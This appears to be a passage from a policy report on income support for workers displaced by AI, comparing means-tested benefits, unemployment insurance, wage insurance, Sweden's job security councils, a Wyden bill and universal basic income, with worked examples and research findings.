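Suppose the insurer also laid off Denise at the start of January. She earned $800 a week, the same as Maria, and is raising two children alone. She has $7,000 in savings and receives eight weeks' severance, or $6,400. Unemployment insurance pays her $360 a week, or $1,560 a month, for 26 weeks. Her family spends $2,600 a month.

The means-tested benefit has four invented rules, though each resembles one that real programmes use. It tops up the family's income to $2,000 a month. It subtracts unemployment insurance in full and 60 cents for each dollar of earnings. It pays nothing in a month that starts with more than $10,000 in savings, and severance counts as savings. Ignoring taxes, her first nine months look like this:

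| Month | Savings at start | Unemployment insurance | Wages | Means-tested payment | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $13,400 | $1,560 | 0 | 0 | $1,560 |
| February | $12,360 | $1,560 | 0 | 0 | $1,560 |
| March | $11,320 | $1,560 | 0 | 0 | $1,560 |
| April | $10,280 | $1,560 | 0 | 0 | $1,560 |
| May | $9,240 | $1,560 | 0 | $440 | $2,000 |
| June | $8,640 | $1,560 | 0 | $440 | $2,000 |
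| July | $8,040 | 0 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| August | $7,440 | 0 | 0 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| September | $6,840 | 0 | $2,500 | $500 | $3,000 |

Denise waits four months for her first payment and spends $4,160 of her savings in the meantime. In April she is only $280 over the limit. A neighbour with the same income who had spent her severance on a car in January might have qualified in February, because many programmes ignore the value of a car.

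The strongest argument for the benefit here is its value to Denise from July, when her unemployment insurance runs out. Without it, she would have had no income in July and August, and her family, which had no savings at the start of the year, would have been in serious trouble.

In September she takes a job that pays $2,500 a month, below her old wage of about $3,470. Her benefit falls by $1,500, which acts as a tax on her new job, so her total income rises by only $1,000. She keeps 40 cents of each dollar she earns, or about 32 cents after American payroll taxes, and she may also have to pay for childcare.

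Extra earnings can raise a family's income even less when several benefits shrink together. Bruckmeier calculates the income of a German couple with two children and one earner under the 2024 rules, assuming they claim every benefit available. If the earner's gross pay rises from €3,000 to €4,000 a month, the family has only €88 more after rent. At gross pay of €2,000, the family has €2,378 after rent if it claims its benefits and €1,268 if it doesn't.

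Changing the rules to rely on last year's tax return could leave Denise with nothing in all nine months. Her return would show earnings of $41,600, above the $40,000 annual limit, so officials would refuse her until a newer return was available. By then she would be back in work.

A partner's pay could have the same effect. If Denise lived with someone who earned $3,400 a month, officials would subtract $2,040 and she would never get a payment. Maria's husband earns about $5,830 a month, so they would subtract about $3,500. A higher guarantee for couples would help, but Maria would receive nothing unless it exceeded that amount, even after her unemployment insurance ran out. She and her husband would not be destitute, but they would have lost more than a third of their earnings while their mortgage stayed the same.

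### What means testing does well

With a fixed budget, a means test can allow much larger payments to people in poverty. Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, 100 of them in poverty, and a relief budget of $100,000 a month. An equal payment to every adult would be $100, while a payment limited to those in poverty could be $1,000.

Low take-up reduces this advantage. If only 60 of the 100 poor people in town claim, the average across all 100 is $600, still six times the equal payment, and $40,000 is left over. The equal payment would give them more on average only if take-up fell below 10%. But the 40 who don't claim receive nothing instead of $100, and they may include people who are too ill or overwhelmed to apply.

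British payments differ in a similar way, though the two main ones serve different purposes. In 2023, Universal Credit paid an average of £858 a month to each family that received it, while Child Benefit, which goes to most families with children, paid £157. In France, Gayet estimates that full take-up of the in-work benefit would have given 500,000 poor households an average of €130 more a month. If every eligible household had also received the RSA, the poverty rate would have been 0.7 percentage points lower.

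Child Benefit also gives a rough idea of what happens when a government adds an income test to a simple payment. In 2013 the UK introduced a charge that takes back some or all of the benefit from higher earners. Official take-up fell from 96% in 2010 to 88% in recent years. Take-up in the highest-income quarter dropped by more than ten percentage points in 2013, but it stayed above 90% in the other three income quarters until 2021. Most of the early fall was therefore among people who stood to lose much of the money anyway, and the test did not immediately deter poorer families from claiming.

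Child Benefit differs from the test Denise faced because families apply without proving that they are poor, and the tax system later recovers money from the better-off. A government could pay relief to displaced workers in the same way, then use the next tax return to recover some of it from households that turned out to have high incomes. However, some families would receive an unexpected bill after spending the money.

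### Automatic enrolment

If eligible people don't claim benefits mainly because claiming takes work, the government could do that work itself. Austria reduced non-take-up of social assistance by more than 40% after introducing national standards and a simpler application, according to research that Popova and colleagues cite. Austrian claimants still had to apply, but other governments have gone further.

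In 2021 the US tax authority paid the expanded child tax credit in monthly instalments to about 35 million families, mostly without an application, using incomes and bank details from earlier tax returns. The credit's income limit did not prevent quick payment on this scale. However, parents who had not filed a return had to register, and they included some of the poorest families. Automatic payment from tax records misses the same people whom Linos and colleagues could not persuade to file.

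Germany automatically tests income for its basic pension supplement, which raises the pensions of people who worked for many years at low pay. Pensioners do not have to apply, because the pension office gets income data directly from the tax office. Bruns and Klenk (2025), in *Automated Income Verification*, treat this as proof that automatic testing is feasible, but think that wider use would require common definitions of income and better links between registers. The income data are usually about two years old. This matters little for a pensioner whose income barely changes, but it would make the test almost useless for a worker who was recently laid off.

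Scotland automatically pays a winter heating payment to people who already receive certain low-income benefits, according to the Scottish Government's *Take-up Rates of Scottish Benefits* (2025). This should produce nearly complete take-up among those people, but a family that never claimed a qualifying benefit misses the heating payment as well. Linking benefits can also encourage people to claim the qualifying one. Applications for Pension Credit rose by 44% in the year after the British government made winter fuel payments depend on it, according to DWP's *Pension Credit applications and awards* (2025). They then fell by 34% in 2025/26, according to Workplace Journal's *Pension Credit applications see sharp annual decline* (2026).

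France has kept the application but removed much of the paperwork. Since March 2025, 6.4 million recipients of the RSA and the in-work benefit have received a quarterly income declaration with the figures already filled in. In July 2026 the family benefits agency extended this to first claims, which could help more than a million new applicants a year, according to *RSA et prime d'activité* (2026). Pre-filling makes claiming less work, but it doesn't help people who don't know the benefit exists. It is too early to tell how much the change to first claims has raised take-up.

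Recent payroll records would be much more useful than tax returns for checking displaced workers' incomes. Britain's Universal Credit uses monthly payroll reports from employers to adjust payments as claimants' earnings change, though people must first make a claim. American states receive similar reports only once a quarter, so they would have to collect the reports more often or combine them with new claims for unemployment insurance, which show right away who has lost a job.

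Even monthly payroll data would not show Denise's savings, and officials would need to know who lived with Maria before they could count her husband's pay. The government could collect this information through an application, but that would bring back much of the burden. Or it could pay both women automatically by testing only each worker's own recent earnings, but Maria would then get the same help as Denise despite her husband's $70,000 salary.

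## Covering every displaced worker whatever the cause

Officials have much less to check when relief covers any job loss than when they must apply a cause test or a means test, and employers already report most of the necessary information to the state. Unemployment insurance works this way, and the Economic Policy Institute wants to use it to reduce the harm of losing a job "for any reason". A government can improve this programme before anyone agrees on how many jobs AI has eliminated. If AI eliminates fewer than people fear, the improvements will still help workers in the next ordinary recession. But unemployment insurance currently reaches a minority of unemployed Americans, and payments often stop long before recipients' losses end.

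### Who gets unemployment insurance

Cramer and Nunn found that in the median state, only 23% of unemployed people were drawing benefits in 2024. Equitable Growth cites a 2022 federal figure that almost 75% of "potentially eligible" unemployed people had not applied. They were only "potentially" eligible because the survey covered people who had worked in the past year, including many who had quit or earned too little to qualify. But confusing rules also put off some people who would have qualified.

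Even if everyone eligible applied, the programme would miss new graduates and most self-employed people. In an ordinary year, about a third of American claimants use up their regular benefits.

A claimant's benefits depend heavily on the state. Florida has long capped them at $275 a week and pays them for as few as 12 weeks, so Maria might get a total of $3,300 there. She could get $11,440 in a state that paid her $440 a week for 26 weeks. Washington and Massachusetts have maximum benefits of more than $1,000 a week, but she earned too little to receive that much.

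Employers also affect who claims. American states generally raise an employer's unemployment tax when its former workers draw benefits, so an employer can save money by disputing their claims. In *Firms and Unemployment Insurance Take-Up*, Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury (2022) used Washington State records and found that workers were less likely to claim if their former employer tended to appeal against claims, which suggests that the prospect of a dispute discourages people from claiming. Low-wage workers were less likely to claim than workers on median pay, and more likely to face an appeal if they did. Differences between employers explained part of both gaps. The programme's main targeting error was that eligible people did not apply.

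Employers could still dispute claims even if relief no longer depended on whether AI caused the job loss. An insurer that laid off 25 clerks at once could hardly deny it, but an employer that lets one person go can more easily argue that she quit or broke a rule.

The federal government may soon make unemployment benefits harder to keep. In November 2026 the Labor Department proposed requiring claimants in every state to complete at least five job searches a week, according to CBS News' *Trump administration proposes stricter work search rules to qualify for unemployment benefits*. Many states now require two or three. Over 26 weeks, Maria would have to complete 130 searches instead of 52 to 78. The department says a national minimum would strengthen claimants' attachment to the labour market. It could do so where employers are hiring, but if AI has left few vacancies for billing clerks,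 many of her applications would have little chance of success.

### The 2020–21 expansion

In March 2020 Congress tried to fix most of these problems at once. It added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit until the end of July and paid for 13 more weeks of benefits. It also created Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary programme for self-employed people and others who could not get ordinary benefits. These measures were separate from the cheques that went to most households.

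Congress wanted to replace the average worker's full wage. Topping up each person's benefit to their old pay would have been more precise, but many states had decades-old computer systems that could not calculate millions of individual supplements quickly. Everyone therefore got the same $600, roughly the gap between the average benefit and the average wage. The table shows the effect on three workers, using invented state benefits.

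| Worker | Old weekly pay | State benefit | Benefit plus $600 | Share of old pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time cleaner | $300 | $150 | $750 | 250% |
| Maria | $800 | $440 | $1,040 | 130% |
| Software developer | $2,500 | $500 | $1,100 | 44% |

In *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020), Ganong, Noel and Vavra calculated that 76% of workers eligible for regular benefits could get more than their old pay. The median eligible worker could get 145% of their old pay.

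The Labor Department's inspector general found that states took an average of 25 days after the law passed to start paying even the flat supplement. They took 38 days to start paying self-employed workers and 50 days to start paying the extra weeks of benefits, and many claimants waited longer.

Claims from self-employed workers were the hardest to check because no employer had reported their earnings or could confirm that their work had stopped. At first, claimants only had to certify that they had lost work for one of several listed reasons connected with Covid. This was formally a test of cause, but officials had little way to check the answers. Criminals filed large numbers of claims under stolen identities, and in December 2020 Congress began to require proof of past work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, estimated in 2023 that fraud cost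 between $100 billion and $135 billion across all the pandemic unemployment programmes, or 11% to 15% of the benefits paid.

A stricter rule about causes would have done little to prevent these losses, because someone using a stolen identity can just as easily claim that AI took the job. The losses are therefore a weak argument against any-cause relief. Before the crisis began, states needed better ways to confirm who claimants were and what they had earned. A government that wants to cover freelancers displaced by AI would need them too.

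The unemployment supplements achieved Congress's main aim. In *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2024) used bank records and found that the supplements raised spending a lot and slowed people's return to work only a little.

Some of the best evidence on job search comes from June 2021, when 22 states withdrew the federal benefits early. *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance* (Coombs, Dube and colleagues, 2021) compared people in those states who had been receiving benefits in April with similar people in states that kept paying. After eight weeks, the withdrawal had reduced the share receiving benefits by 35 percentage points and raised the share in work by 4.4 points. About eight people lost benefits for each additional person who found a job. On average, people lost $278 a week in benefits, earned $14 more and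 spent $145 less.

Employers were hiring eagerly in mid-2021, so a shortage of vacancies doesn't explain this small response. But some people were still afraid of catching Covid or had children at home, and eight weeks is a short time. People also knew that the benefits would end in September. Permanently paying most workers more than their old wage could reduce job search much more.

### Wage insurance

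Wage insurance starts when a displaced worker takes a new job, which is when unemployment insurance stops. The largest American version was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance and covered only workers aged 50 or over in groups that officials had certified as hurt by trade. Under the rules from 2011, it paid up to half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000 (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*). The new job could not pay more than $50,000 a year.

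Suppose Maria is 52 and takes a new job at $600 a week, $200 less than before. Wage insurance pays her $100 a week, so she reaches the $10,000 limit after 100 weeks, just under two years.

Maria gets less if she takes longer to find work. The two years begin when a worker starts a new job or when her unemployment insurance runs out, whichever comes first. If Maria's insurance ran out after 26 weeks and she started the job after 52, she would have 78 weeks left and could collect only $7,800.

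The income limit also creates a sharp cutoff. A claims manager who used to earn $75,000 could collect $10,000 after taking a job at $49,900, but nothing after taking one at $50,100.

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested the programme by comparing people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. Their data covered 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To allow for this, they made the same comparison among workers whose trade petitions had been refused, who faced the same disability rules but could not get wage insurance.

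Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and the difference disappeared after four years. They earned over $18,000 more during those four years, not counting the wage insurance payments. Workers slightly too young to qualify earned an average of $68,630 in the same period, so the gain was about 26%.

Most of the gain came from finding work sooner. Over four years, eligible workers spent about 16 fewer weeks without a job. Hyman and colleagues found no evidence of lower wages in the new jobs, although a wage subsidy could in theory lead people to accept worse jobs than they needed to. They also found no effect on whether people changed industry or moved elsewhere. At least around age 50, wage insurance did not produce the shift from shrinking industries to growing ones that some advocates had hoped for.

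The researchers calculate that the programme more than paid for itself, because the government collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits. This might not hold for a much larger programme. A few thousand workers who search harder can fill vacancies without much effect on other applicants, but millions would compete with one another, especially if AI had reduced the number of vacancies.

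The size of the gain is also a reason for some caution. In the 2021 study of Virginia, about 30% of trade-displaced workers aged 50 to 54 received wage insurance. If the national rate was similar and only recipients benefited, each would have gained about $60,000, nearly as much as the slightly younger workers earned in four years. Eligibility can encourage people to search harder, even those who end up in well-paid jobs and collect nothing, but this effect would have to be large to explain the result.

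Younger workers could also get training and extended benefits, which kept some of them out of work for a while and probably widened the early gap in employment. A model in the 2024 study suggests that the results don't depend on this alternative. In Virginia, however, the older group's employment advantage disappeared after three years, and their earnings relative to their old pay then fell slightly below the younger group's. Wage insurance therefore seems to bring people back to work sooner without leading to better pay.

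Results elsewhere were less encouraging. Canada offered a random sample of displaced workers in five cities 75% of their lost wages for two years. The effects were modest and few people collected the money, partly because they had to find full-time work within 26 weeks. Germany offered half of lost wages in the first year and 30% in the second to workers aged 50 or over, who had to apply before starting their new job. When researchers told people about the programme, awareness rose but take-up hardly did, and the estimated effects on employment were too imprecise to support firm conclusions. Other German research found minimal effects and reported that job agencies took little interest in the scheme.

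These results are better evidence about restrictive rules than about wage insurance itself, since a programme can't do much for people who never collect. But they also show that other governments may not be able to repeat the American results. A state could avoid some of these problems by using payroll records to find workers who had taken a lower-paid job and offering them payments without a separate application.

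Extending wage insurance to all displaced workers would remove the trade petition, which is the slowest part of the American process. In the January 2026 survey of displaced workers, about 1.1 million people a year had lost long-held jobs, and 66% of them were working again. If half of those back at work qualified because they earned less than before, and each collected the full $10,000, the program would cost roughly $3.6 billion for each year's displaced workers, before any savings. Including people who had held their jobs for less than three years could more than double that cost.

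The economist Robert Litan has advocated forms of wage insurance since the 1980s. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, he now argues for broader "transition insurance" against disruption from AI and estimates its cost.

### Sweden's job security councils

In Sweden, employers and unions jointly run much of the support for displaced workers through organisations called job security councils. The council for white-collar workers in private companies began in 1974, and the one for blue-collar workers in 2004. The OECD describes both in *Back to Work: Sweden* (2015). Employers fund the councils by contributing about 0.3% of payroll, which would be about $125 a year for someone on Maria's old wage.

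Sweden's job security councils help workers whose employers dismiss them because of a "shortage of work". Swedish law uses this term for almost any dismissal unrelated to the worker's conduct, so it covers workers replaced by a chatbot or a foreign contractor as well as those whose employer lost a client. The councils give each worker an adviser, help with applications and sometimes a short course. Unemployment benefits come from separate funds, although some older white-collar workers also get an extra payment from their council.

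This arrangement avoids two of the American problems. An employer pays the same contribution rate however many of its former workers use the council, so it has no reason to contest their claims. An adviser can also start helping workers as soon as the employer gives notice, often months before their last day. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, Maria might still have been waiting for a decision after her job ended.

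According to the OECD, about 85% of displaced workers in Sweden found a new job within a year, one of the highest rates among its member countries. Sweden's job security councils probably contributed to this, but Swedish workers also get long notice periods, and the figure includes people whom no council helped. The councils have tended to miss workers on temporary contracts and those whose employers had not signed a collective agreement. Since 2022 the state has offered basic support to people without such an agreement.

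American unions would find this difficult to copy because their membership is at a historic low, whereas collective agreements cover about nine in ten Swedish workers. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, sees low membership as a reason to involve unions. He proposes that they run a new system of jobless benefits and retraining, which would bring them into contact with workers who have never belonged to a union. Unions could also help people claim benefits, and would have less reason than employers to discourage claims. But a government would have to decide who served workers in places with hardly any unions, and some employers and legislators would object because the plan would strengthen organised labour.

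### Senator Wyden's bill

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, a draft he released in October 2026, would keep the state programmes but set national minimum standards. States would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace 75% of a claimant's average weekly pay in their best recent quarter. They could still cap payments, but at no less than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. These rules would apply by January 2028.

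Maria would get $600 a week. A state could cap her benefit below that only if its average weekly wage was under $900. In Florida, her maximum total benefit would rise from $3,300 to $15,600.

The bill would also help people who have recently started work. Suppose a graduate begins her first job in April and loses it in early October. Most states ignore the latest completed quarter when they add up past earnings, so they would count only her pay from April to June. The bill would make them count July to September as well if she needed it to qualify, which could double the earnings on her record. For people who had recently been ill or taken unpaid leave to care for someone, states would have to look back at least another year.

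Claimants could look for part-time work and keep more of what they earned. If Maria earned $300 a week part-time, the state would have to ignore at least $200 of it, a third of her weekly benefit. If it deducted the other $100, she would receive $500 in benefits and $300 in wages, for a total of $800, the same as her old full-time pay. This would make it easier for her to accept a small job while looking for a better one. It would also give her little financial reason to take a full-time job at her old wage before the benefits ran out.

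*Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (Senate Finance Committee, 2026) describes a new jobseeker's allowance for people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, including gig workers. An earlier version of the reform set the allowance at $250 a week and included people looking for their first job (Senate Finance Committee, 2023). With a flat payment, states would not have to reconstruct a freelancer's past income, but they would still have to verify each claimant's identity and unemployment, which they failed to do in 2020.

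The bill then brings back a cause test for one extra benefit, "Transition Wages", which workers displaced by technological change could get while they retrain. Blake reports that these could last up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a report of income support for up to two years. If the payments matched Maria's unemployment benefit, 26 weeks would be worth another $15,600 to her. To get them, she would again have to persuade someone that the chatbot contributed to her job loss.

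A mistake would do less harm here than in a programme that paid only workers displaced by AI. If officials wrongly refused Maria the extra months, she would still keep her ordinary benefits. Congress could also drop the test and offer the extra months to anyone displaced from a shrinking occupation who enrolled in training.

Wyden would raise money for worker assistance with a separate tax on data centre operators. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, supports Wyden's unemployment bill, but Republicans controlled the Finance Committee when it was released. Blake thought the bill was unlikely to get through the committee without support from both parties.

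### Paying people who would soon find work anyway

Relief for every displaced worker, whatever the cause, will go to many who would have managed without it. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, Michael Solon and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, argue that a larger safety net could also keep millions of people out of work.

Weekly benefits limit the first problem because they stop when a person finds a job. Suppose 100 displaced workers can each claim $400 a week for up to 26 weeks. Sixty find work after 8 weeks and 25 after 16, while the other 15 use all 26. The programme costs $508,000, and the 60 who found work quickly get about 38% of it. If the government divided the same money equally among all 100, those 60 would get 60% of it, and the 15 who used all 26 weeks would get $5,080 each instead of $10,400.

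Wage insurance works similarly at a later stage, because someone who finds a job at the same pay gets nothing. Neither benefit requires officials to predict which workers will struggle.

Benefits can also lead people to stay unemployed for longer, though this is not always wasteful. In *Moral Hazard versus Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance*, Chetty (2008) estimated that about 60% of the effect of benefits on how long Americans stay unemployed comes from easing a shortage of cash, and the rest from a weaker incentive to work. People with no savings may have to take the first job they can find, and benefits give them time to look for a more suitable one.

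A trial in Kentucky shows that at least some people who are expected to struggle to find work can return to it sooner. The state predicted which new claimants were likely to use up their benefits and required some of them to attend job-search services or training to keep being paid. Where there were too few places for people with the same predicted risk, officials chose among them at random. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, found that those required to attend drew benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks. Many of them stopped claiming soon after getting the letter that told them to attend, before the services began.

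A government worried about paying people who need little help could extend benefits instead of raising the weekly amount. In the earlier example, extending them from 26 weeks to 52 would cost at most another $156,000 if nobody changed how they searched, and all of it would go to the 15 people still without a job after six months. Some of the other 85 might take longer to find work because they knew they had more time. The cost would also be much higher if AI had eliminated so many jobs that most of the 100 were still looking after six months.

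## Paying everyone

Officials have to confirm that a worker lost her job before she can collect unemployment insurance, and the payments stop when she finds another. A universal payment has neither condition. Maria would not have to explain the chatbot, hand over her husband's payslips or report a new job, and the insurer would have no claim to dispute. She would not have to wait for the money either, because the payments would have started before the layoff.

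Denise would also keep all of a universal payment of $1,000 a month after finding work, whereas her means-tested benefit fell by $1,500 when she took a job at $2,500 a month. But the government has to raise the money for universal payments, and if it used income tax, Denise would lose part of her new wage to the tax.

### Who counts as everyone

To pay everyone, a government needs a register of people, a way to send each of them money and a rule about residence. Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a state fund built on oil revenue. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) reports that people must have lived there for at least 12 months to qualify. Refugees and permanent residents who are not citizens can get the dividend, but people who spent the previous year in prison for a felony cannot. Each child gets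 a separate payment.

The rule about children makes a large difference. If only adults received $1,000 a month, Maria and her husband would get $2,000 between them, while Denise and her two children would get $1,000. If each child also received $1,000, Denise's family would get $3,000.

Even the adults-only payment would give Denise $9,000 over the nine months after her layoff, compared with $5,380 from the means-tested benefit. But in July and August, when she had no other income, she would get $1,000 a month instead of $2,000.

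### What the pandemic cheques showed

The United States came closest to paying everyone in 2020 and 2021, when Congress approved three rounds of payments to most households. These were one-off sums, and people with high incomes got less or nothing. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, already had most people's incomes and addresses, so it could pay them without an application.

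The first payments, of up to $1,200 per adult, went out on 10 April 2020, two weeks after the president signed the law. By 3 June the IRS had sent about 159 million. States took an average of 25 days to start paying the $600 unemployment supplement in the same law.

By one early estimate, 12 million eligible people were at risk of missing out on payments because they did not have to file tax returns. Even if all of them had missed out, the IRS would have reached about 93% of those eligible within two months. The true share was probably a little higher, since one payment often covered a whole family. Even 93% is far above the take-up of most means-tested benefits.

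The people who missed out were often the poorest. The Government Accountability Office found that those who had trouble getting their money included people who had never filed a tax return, had no bank account, had little or no internet access or were homeless. Families with mixed immigration status also had trouble. Officials wrote to about 9 million people who seemed to be eligible. In May 2021 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration identified about 10 million more people who might be eligible, but the IRS declined to pursue those cases, according to the inspector general's report *Processing of Recovery Rebate Credit Claims During the 2021 Filing Season* (2022).

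Most newly displaced workers would be easy to reach this way, because they earned a salary last year and probably filed a tax return. A graduate who has never had a job might not be on file. To include everyone, a government would have to build the register in advance and have a way to pay people without bank accounts.

The first round of stimulus payments had an improper payment rate of about 2%, GAO reported in September 2020. The rate for unemployment insurance usually exceeds 10%. The IRS still had trouble checking who qualified years later, when it automatically paid people who seemed to have overlooked the Recovery Rebate Credit on their 2021 tax returns. It paid 300,000 people who were ineligible, according to TIGTA's *Recovery Rebate Credit Payments Were Issued to 300,000 Ineligible Taxpayers* (2026). These payments totaled $447.8 million, and many of the recipients were immigrants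 or people who had already been paid, according to Accounting Today's *IRS sent $447.8M in RRC payments to ineligible taxpayers*.

### Whether people work less

The cheques stopped too soon to show how people would behave if the money kept coming. The best American evidence on that comes from OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) randomly chose 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month from November 2020 to October 2023, and compared them with 2,000 others who received $50 a month. All lived in Texas or Illinois, were aged 21 to 40 and had low or moderate household incomes, averaging about $29,900 a year. About 58% had a job at the start.

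The researchers' preferred estimate is that the payments reduced the share of recipients in work by 3.9 percentage points. The estimate was 2.2 points using the surveys alone and 6.6 points using employers' payroll reports, which leave out most gig work. Recipients worked one to two hours a week less on average, and their partners cut back by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 29 cents, so $12,000 a year raised its total income by roughly $8,500.

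Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Ludden (2024), in *As new tech threatens jobs, Silicon Valley promotes no-strings cash aid*, describes a single father who immediately asked his boss for shorter hours to be with his four-year-old son. An economist would count this as lost labour, but the father presumably thought it was a good use of the money.

Some supporters of basic income hope that the payments will let people wait for better jobs. Ludden reports that one woman took a pay cut for a job with better prospects and later earned close to six figures, but this was rare. Vivalt and colleagues found no overall improvement in job quality and ruled out an average wage gain of more than 60 cents. Recipients' periods without work lasted an average of 0.8 months longer than those in the comparison group, which averaged 7.8 months.

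That last result is probably the most relevant to displaced workers, but the trial did not select people who had just lost a job. A developer who has lost a $130,000 salary might search just as hard with an extra $1,000 a month. Recipients also knew that the money would stop after three years, which gave them a reason to stay in work, so a permanent payment might have a larger effect.

The results of Germany's pilot were more favorable to basic income. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 people who received €1,200 a month for three years from June 2021 with 1,580 who did not. It found no effect on employment. Recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week, and about 3% moved to part-time work, though that shift was not statistically significant. The government lost about €90 a month per recipient in taxes and social contributions, or 7.5%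 of the payment, but this estimate is also uncertain.

With so few recipients, the German researchers could only rule out employment effects larger than five percentage points in either direction. The American estimate of 3.9 points fits within that range, so the two results are compatible. The German participants were also an unusual group, aged 21 to 40, living alone and not unemployed at the start.

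*Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction among recipients in the German trial. In the American trial, similar gains faded after the first year. Neither trial can show whether cash would repair the damage that job loss does to health, because the German participants were not unemployed at the start and only some of the Americans were.

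The smaller American pilots had more favourable results. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, counted 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025, including 30 randomised trials with published results on employment. The average estimated effect across those 30 was a gain in employment of 0.8 percentage points, but across the four that paid at least 500 people it was a fall of 3.2 points. Half of the 30 paid no more than 151 people, and the typical trial lost touch with more than a third of its participants. I would therefore put more weight on the larger trials, particularly OpenResearch's, which still had answers from 96% of participants near the end.

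### Keeping the money after finding a job

In 2017 Finland replaced the basic unemployment benefit of 2,000 randomly chosen people with €560 a month for two years. This was roughly what their old benefit had paid after tax, so those who stayed out of work were no richer (Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen, *Removing Welfare Traps*, 2021). But recipients no longer had to look for a job, and they kept the €560 if they found one.

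This made work pay much better. Under the old rules, an average claimant who took a job at €2,000 a month lost about €1,310 of it to taxes and reduced benefits. In the trial the loss was about €850, so the same job left the claimant about €460 a month better off.

In the first year, basic income recipients worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days, and the difference could easily have been chance. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more. But the government tightened unemployment benefit rules in January 2018, and the change affected the two groups differently, so nobody can tell how much of the later gain came from the basic income.

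This should give some comfort to people who worry that claimants will stop looking for work if nobody makes them, but disappoint those who hoped that better incentives would get many more people into jobs. Both effects were small, perhaps because many participants had been unemployed for a long time and a third had only a basic education. Their problems differ from those of a billing clerk with 15 years' experience.

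Most workers like her were not in the trial, which excluded Finns whose unemployment benefits were linked to their old pay. Those benefits go to people who have worked recently and belong to an unemployment fund. They averaged €1,371 a month before tax, about twice the flat rate, so moving such a worker to €560 would have meant a large cut.

Finland also did not raise anyone's taxes to pay for the trial. VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment failed to produce any sizable short-term employment* points out that the trial's incentives to work were better than any realistic nationwide policy could offer. If a government paid everyone €560 and recovered the cost through income tax, the clerk's €460 gain from working would shrink.

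### When a whole state gets paid

When 1,000 people scattered over two states get a cheque, their spending does not noticeably affect the number of jobs. A payment to everyone might increase it, because shops and restaurants would need more staff. Alaska's dividend is the best case for studying this effect.

Jones and Marinescu had no unpaid Alaskans to use as a comparison, so they combined other states into a weighted mix that resembled Alaska before 1982, then compared the two after the dividend began. Employment was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in the mix, effectively no difference. The share of people working part-time was 1.8 points higher, either because full-time workers cut their hours or because people who had not been working took part-time jobs.

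Jones and Marinescu use studies of Swedish lottery winners to estimate that the extra income alone would reduce employment by about 1.7 points. They estimate that the extra spending would raise it by about 1 point, for a net fall of 0.7 points. Employment did better than that, though their results varied with the method, and a few alternative methods gave gains of up to 2.8 points. They also found signs that jobs held up better in businesses that serve local customers, as one would expect if spending made the difference.

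Alaska's annual payment is too small for most people to give up a job. From 1996 it usually exceeded $1,000 a person, and in 2015 it was $2,072, about a sixth of $12,000. The money also comes from a fund that invests around the world, so Alaskans have more to spend without paying more tax. If a national government taxed some households to pay all of them, the households that paid the tax would spend less, and the effect on local jobs would probably be weaker. No study has measured what happens when a rich country pays all its adults enough to live on.

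### $12,000 and a lost salary

Suppose two workers lose jobs that paid $40,000 and $90,000, in a country that already gives every adult $12,000 a year. In the last row of the table, each worker's next job pays 25% less, which is about the long-term loss Jacobson and colleagues found in Pennsylvania. The figures exclude taxes and unemployment insurance.

| | $40,000 job | $90,000 job |
|---|---|---|
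| Income before the layoff, with the payment | $52,000 | $102,000 |
| Income in a full year without work | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Payment as a share of the lost pay | 30% | 13% |
| Income in a new job at 25% less pay | $42,000 | $79,500 |

Both workers get the $12,000 before and after the layoff. It gives them a floor but replaces none of their lost earnings, which are $40,000 for one and $90,000 for the other. A family whose mortgage is based on a $102,000 income will quickly be in trouble.

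The floor's one advantage over the more generous programmes is that it does not expire. Wage insurance under Trade Adjustment Assistance ended after two years, but lower pay often lasts much longer. The worker who now makes $30,000 instead of $40,000 would keep receiving more than the missing $10,000 every year.

Abolishing unemployment insurance to help fund the universal payment would be a mistake. Over 26 weeks, Maria could get $11,440 from unemployment insurance but only $6,000 from the universal payment. With both, she would get $17,440, or about 84% of her old pay, before the insurance ran out.

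### The argument over paying everyone

The best argument for a universal payment is that it reaches people who were harmed without being laid off, such as graduates and freelancers who have no termination notice to show. No official would have to decide whether they had suffered a loss or whether AI caused it.

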